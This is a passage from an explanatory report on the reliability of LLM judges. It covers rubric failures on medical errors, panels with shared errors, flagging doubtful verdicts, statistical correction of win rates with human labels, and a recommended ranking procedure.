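A stronger objection to fixed rubrics comes from medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a set of answers only by inserting one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

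The rubric score often stayed the same when an answer was made incorrect. This happened on HealthBench and on *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor for questions from clinicians, even though at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in the newer benchmark (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose received almost the same score as the correct version.

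A second experiment shows why. Farrow and colleagues compared 490 correct medical answers with false ones, using detailed rubrics in which 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. The correct answer scored higher in 79% of the hardest pairs, counting each tie as half. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, this figure fell to 66% and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

A judge and a physician can therefore agree on every criterion and both give full marks to a dangerous answer. A physician comparing two whole answers could notice the wrong dose, but might miss it in a two-minute comparison. Adding a criterion for a particular error helped the judge detect it, but someone has to anticipate the error first.

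### Expert-chosen documents in cybersecurity

Experts can also help a model judge answers by selecting documents for it to read. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026), 30 cybersecurity experts wrote 115 open questions on subjects such as network security and the risks of particular commands. OpenAI's o3 compared pairs of answers and agreed with human experts in 80% of cases on its own, and in over 90% when it was also given documents that experts had selected for the question.

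The documents therefore removed roughly half of the disagreements or more. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 115 questions. If each question supplied one comparison, the margin of error around 80% would be about 7 percentage points. The researchers work for IBM and used this judge to compare IBM's models with others.

The gain could have two causes. The documents supply facts the judge may not know, and the experts' selection shows which facts matter, much as a rubric does. A test with documents from an ordinary web search would help separate the two causes.

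Giving judges the references in the long-form test collection barely changed their accuracy on medical reviews. Documents probably help most when the better answer depends on facts that someone can look up. For the bus reports, the council could give the judge its route lengths and the grid operator's capacity figures. The judge could then detect when a report recommends buses without enough range for the town's routes, but the documents wouldn't help it decide whether eight years is too long to wait for cleaner air.

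## Trials of remedies: rubrics, references, panels and human labels

A judge that has every fact about the town's routes must still decide how much a missing section on the power grid matters. A rubric can specify this in advance. For the bus question, its criteria might include whether the report checks that the grid can charge the fleet, compares winter battery range with the longest route, and gives a source for each purchase price.

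### Who writes the rubric

The cheapest way to get a rubric is to have the judge model write it. In a procedure that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the model first reads only the question. It identifies the task and any stated constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how an answer might fail, and writes four to seven criteria. It then compares the two answers against these criteria.

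A fixed list of criteria makes a judge more consistent, because it can't compare one pair on cost and the next on clarity. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, rubrics written by the judges themselves reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16.1% and contradictions within a judge's full set of preferences by 11.0%.

A rubric written by a model can still be wrong. In *RubricBench*, the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, even though it started from general criteria that people had chosen. One test question asked for something that couldn't be done as described. The human rubric required an answer to point this out, but the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. The judge therefore rewarded an invented solution and penalised a correct refusal for containing no code. A model that overlooks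 an important topic when judging reports may also leave it out of the rubric it writes.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that human-written rubrics raised accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones on 1,147 difficult pairs. The models' rubrics favoured format and length and tended to neglect feasibility and safety.

A model writes better rubrics when it has outside material to work from. Yifei and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini turn sections of published survey articles into questions and reference answers, then write one set of criteria from this material and another from each question alone. They merged the two sets, removed duplicates and kept up to eight items, about 61% of them from the survey-based set. Experts flagged 11% of the items written from the question alone as empty, unclear or wrong, and some of these required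 papers that don't exist. Otherwise the sets were similar, with 84% to 86% of items deserving at least a sentence in an answer.

*RubricRAG* (2026) shows the model human rubrics for similar questions before it writes a new one. The model's rubrics became closer to human ones but still fell short of them. *Xpertbench* (2026) relies more heavily on experts, with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and expert-scored examples for the judge to follow.

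A good rubric doesn't make up for a weak judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges couldn't tell expert writing from a model's even with a rubric. The rubrics that best separated the two came from a model that had seen the expert's text. That result is hard to interpret, because criteria drawn from a text tend to favour it whether or not they are good.

Agreement between judges is also a poor test of a rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split rubrics into smaller criteria and used disagreements among five judges to find which criteria needed clarifying. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

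A reference answer supplies facts the judge may lack. It helped greatly on worked solutions with a known result and hardly at all on medical reviews. Someone has to check the reference, because a judge could mark down a correct report for contradicting an outdated reference.

### Reasons first, or the full range of scores

Asking a judge model for reasons before its verdict is meant to stop it from deciding on a first impression. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks many of its ties, but the two remedies can work against each other.

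Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average of a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring a single answer, the typical spread of its probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model has written that a report is excellent, it puts almost all the probability on a high score, so the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. Leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases when scores were averaged.

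When the judge had to name the better of two answers, having it explain first usually improved accuracy, especially with small models. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for grading, was right on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with an explanation and 33.4% without one. GPT-4o did slightly better without an explanation on RewardBench.

These results suggest asking the model for reasons in pairwise comparisons and leaving them out when averaging scores. The team tested 2024 models with brief explanations, so the advice may not hold for newer models that reason at length before every reply. Averaging requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

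A finer scale can also reduce ties, but the effect depends on whether answers are compared by the model's average, median or most likely score. For GPT-4o, replacing a 9-point scale with a 99-point one cut ties between average scores, rounded to whole points, from 16% of pairs to 3%, and ties between median scores from 17% to 9%. Ties between its most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, although for Llama-3.1-8B they fell from 35% to 24%.

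### Judges trained to grade

Developers can also train a model on graded answers, which could teach it to apply criteria more consistently. A small judge trained this way takes little compute to run. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested six such judges and found that training made most of them more consistent, though a judge can become more consistent without being right more often.

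The 2025 tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi give some evidence on accuracy. The figures below are for averaged scores without explanations.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B, trained to grade | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B, general model | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general model | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, general model | 88.0% | 83.2% |

The trained judge beat a general model of the same size, and on MT-Bench it came close to GPT-4o. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger and was not specially trained as a judge, did as well on MT-Bench and better on RewardBench. Training a model as a judge can therefore improve it without making it a better choice than a newer general model.

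Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even smaller gain when they used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train three small open models as judges. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 61.3% to 62.0%.

Arena's reward model still has the best result of any trained judge. It was trained on millions of votes and closely reproduced the ranking of new systems. But it predicts what Arena's voters like, and a council would need a judge trained on the decisions of people who know about buses.

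### Panels and shared errors

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues argued for replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families. If each model has its own quirks, a majority vote should cancel many of them out. Their panel outperformed single large judges across six datasets.

How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

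0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

In the middle row of the next table, all three judges are wrong together on 10% of pairs, and each makes its remaining errors independently.

| Errors | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 89.6% | 1.5% | 3 |
| Half of each judge's errors shared by all | 86.9% | 13.8% | 1.6 |
| All shared | 80.0% | 20.0% | 1 |

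When judges share errors, the reliability of a unanimous verdict falls far more than the accuracy of the majority vote. In the middle case, the panel is still more accurate than one judge, but about one in seven of its unanimous verdicts is wrong.

The last column uses a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel's average vote is about as precise as that of

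k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the most common of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. However many judges with this correlation a panel adds, it can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

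| Test set | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. Restricting the panel to one judge per family didn't help, because the three most correlated pairs came from different families. Weighting judges by their accuracy barely improved the majority vote.

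The comparison with the best single judge favors that judge, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify it. A user without labels can't do this, and a panel still protects against accidentally picking a poor judge. Many items in the first three sets were also ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

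Hossain and colleagues found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges increased independence but didn't always improve accuracy. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

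Wrong labels could explain part of the high correlation between judges' errors. If 4% of the benchmark's labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, every judge would have a measured accuracy of about 92%, and their measured errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation, but their judges were small and got over a third of pairs wrong. Wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges make few errors.

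Using a panel can also lead researchers to count each vote as separate evidence. Ten judges reading 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent comparisons. In repeated samples from one RewardBench category, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

### Several remedies on the same questions

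Most trials test a single remedy, and the judges and questions differ from trial to trial. Soumik compared nine judging procedures, including a plain instruction, using the same five judges and 400 MT-Bench comparisons for each. The runs date from April to June 2025, so the judges are older models. The next table shows how often the judges matched the human verdict, with ties included.

| Judge | Plain instruction | Both orders | General rubric | Reasons first | Combined |
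|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The general rubric had the judge give scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It changed agreement by about two points at most, probably because it contains no information about the particular question. The combined procedure used this rubric, had the judge reason step by step and ran each pair in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts differed.

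The combined procedure clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Claude's gain from reasoning alone is less certain, because it remains significant under only one of the two statistical tests after correction for 20 comparisons. Flash scored only 1.5 points above Claude, well within the margin of error, so the evidence suggests that it did about as well for a fifteenth of the price (about $0.001 per evaluation against $0.015). Soumik draws the stronger conclusion that a cheap judge with the right procedure can outperform leading models.

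The same remedies had different effects on LLMBar, whose pairs contain one better answer and one that only looks appealing. Reasoning raised Claude's score from 74.0% to 87.0%. Judging in both orders lowered GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%, and the combined procedure lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Much of this loss comes from the tie rule. On MT-Bench, people judged 24% of the sampled pairs to be ties, so some of the ties the rule adds are correct. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, a single call would be right about half the time, but the rule records a tie and scores zero. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is therefore what we would expect if its verdict changed on about 22% of pairs, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o became worse at recognising good answers.

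Higher agreement with people also didn't mean less bias. Under the combined procedure, GPT-4o's lean towards longer answers went from −4 to +28 points, and Claude's from −12 to +14. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's lean towards formatted text from 68 to 49 points, but under the combined procedure it was 73. Agreement with human votes may have risen partly because people also prefer longer answers.

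### Finding the verdicts that a person should check

Flagging sends doubtful verdicts to a person rather than trying to improve them. The October 2026 method by Ba and colleagues needs no human labels, but it needs a panel of judges and the probability that each judge gives to its verdict.

Its risk score combines the three warning signs mentioned earlier: the panel's uncertainty (u), a mismatch between individual judges and what the others predict (c), and sensitivity to changed conditions (s). The method converts each sign to a percentile relative to other items and calculates

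risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

If a comparison of two bus reports is at the 50th percentile for uncertainty, the 60th for mismatch and the 95th for sensitivity, its risk is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.78. A simple average would give 0.68, so the formula gives extra weight to a single very high percentile.

The next table compares the panel's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that a method rated safest. The last column uses the best of four simpler measures on each test set.

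| Test set | All items | Safest half, new method | Safest half, best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval, made-up facts | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval², general questions | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

If the error rate on the safest half of the Chatbot Arena items is 19.5%, it must be about 49% on the other half. The panel's verdicts on that half were hardly better than chance, so sending those items to people would be worthwhile. The simpler measures achieve most of this benefit, so a team without access to probabilities could start by flagging every pair where its judges disagree or where swapping the order changes the verdict.

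These methods can't reliably detect an error that every judge makes confidently under every condition. If all the judges prefer the whole-fleet report because none of them accounts for the grid, the comparison will look safe.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Human labels can remove a judge's average lean from a ranking without anyone knowing its cause. Let J be 1 when the judge prefers system X and 0 when it prefers the other system, and let H be the human verdict on the same item. For every item, H = J − (J − H), so

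average H = average J − average (J − H).

The average of J comes from thousands of the judge's comparisons. The last term is the judge's average error, and a random sample with human labels is enough to estimate it. Suppose the judge gives X a 60% win rate across all comparisons. On the labelled sample, X's win rate is 58% according to the judge and 52% according to humans. The judge therefore overstates X's win rate by six points, and the corrected win rate is 60 − (58 − 52) = 54%.

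Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any sample size, provided that the labelled items are a random sample. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m,

where p is the judge's win rate for X, n is the number of items that only the judge grades, m is the number of labelled items, d is the share of items on which the judge and humans disagree, and b is the judge's average error.

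With 5,000 items graded only by the judge, 200 labelled items and 20% disagreement, the first term is 0.6 × 0.4/5,000 = 0.00005 and the second is (0.20 − 0.06²)/200 = 0.00098, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00103, or about 6.3 points.

| Labelled items | Margin of the corrected win rate | Margin using only the human labels |
|---|---|---|
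| 50 | ±12.4 points | ±13.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.3 points | ±6.9 points |
| 800 | ±3.4 points | ±3.5 points |

With 200 labels, the corrected 54% has a margin of 6.3 points, so it isn't clearly above 50%. It would take about 530 labels for 54% to be clearly above 50%. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 1.4 points, which would give a false impression of certainty. Grading ten times as many items with the judge would reduce the corrected margin only to 6.2 points.

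The same labels can give a more precise estimate. The corrected figure can also be written as 52 + (60 − 58), which is the human result plus an adjustment for how the labelled sample differs from the rest. If the judge is noisy, the adjustment should get less than full weight. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which gives 52 + 0.59 × 2 = 53.2%, with a margin of 5.6 points. The 200 labels then give about the same precision as roughly 300 human labels would alone. This gain is within the twofold limit that usually applies when the judge is no better than the systems it grades.

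*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes another correction, based on how often the judge recognises good answers and how often it rejects bad ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that this approach is less precise. But a team could measure those two rates once and reuse them for new systems, if the rates stayed the same.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's rates of correctly identifying right and wrong answers may not carry over from one system to another. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives an index that is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its index was 0.38 for one system and 0.09 for another. In one of Fiedler's tests, reusing one system's rates for the other reversed the comparison between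 the two systems, and the uncertainty interval made the wrong result look certain.

For example, suppose a judge gives system X 60% and system Z 57%, but overrates X by six points and Z by one. The true figures are 54% and 56%. Subtracting six points from both scores gives 54% and 51%, so X still ranks above Z, even though Z is better.

Judges' scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six judges score 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had given the topics almost equal average scores. The judges' combined scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". Yet standard tests on the judges' scores found significant differences between three of the six pairs of topics. Correcting the scores with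 30 human-scored essays per topic left no significant differences.

The judges had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Such small biases barely affect kappa, but with hundreds of essays they are enough to produce a false result. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different samples of human-scored essays, the overall test showed a difference for 5% of the samples, about the rate expected by chance.

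Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system, with 15 as the absolute minimum, and advises against using those labels to improve the judge's instruction. If they are used that way, the judge will look more accurate on the labelled items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. In the win-rate example, 30 labels would leave a margin of about 16 points, so many more are needed to compare systems with similar win rates.

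### A procedure for ranking long answers

1. **Write the criteria before reading the answers.** Someone who knows the subject should write or revise them for each question. This addresses a judge's tendency to overlook important points or change its priorities between pairs. Leave room for serious errors that the criteria don't mention.
2. **Supply facts that the judge can't be expected to know**, such as the town's route lengths. This addresses gaps in its knowledge.
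3. **Hide the systems' names and put all answers in the same format.** This reduces the influence of labels and presentation.
4. **Compare answers in pairs, ask for reasons first, and run both orders.** This addresses hasty verdicts and position bias. Decide in advance how to count pairs on which the two orders disagree.
5. **Repeat a sample of comparisons unchanged and with a reworded instruction.** This shows how much of the result depends on chance or phrasing. Spend any extra calls on the pairs that change.
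6. **Add a capable judge from another company if the budget allows.** Its disagreement can reveal self-preference and other individual quirks, but its agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.
7. **Have a person read the pairs on which verdicts conflict, plus a few unanimous ones.** This catches some of the errors that all the judges share.
8. **Collect human labels on a random sample for every pair of systems, and correct each win rate separately.** This removes the judge's average lean. Keep these labels apart from any used to choose or adjust the judge.
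9. **Report the corrected win rates with their margins, counting each question once.** This prevents repeated calls and extra judges from passing as extra evidence. Systems that the margins can't separate should share a place in the ranking.

The last two steps apply only to rankings over many questions. A council choosing between two bus reports can use the first seven steps, but the correction can't show whether the judge is right about those two reports.
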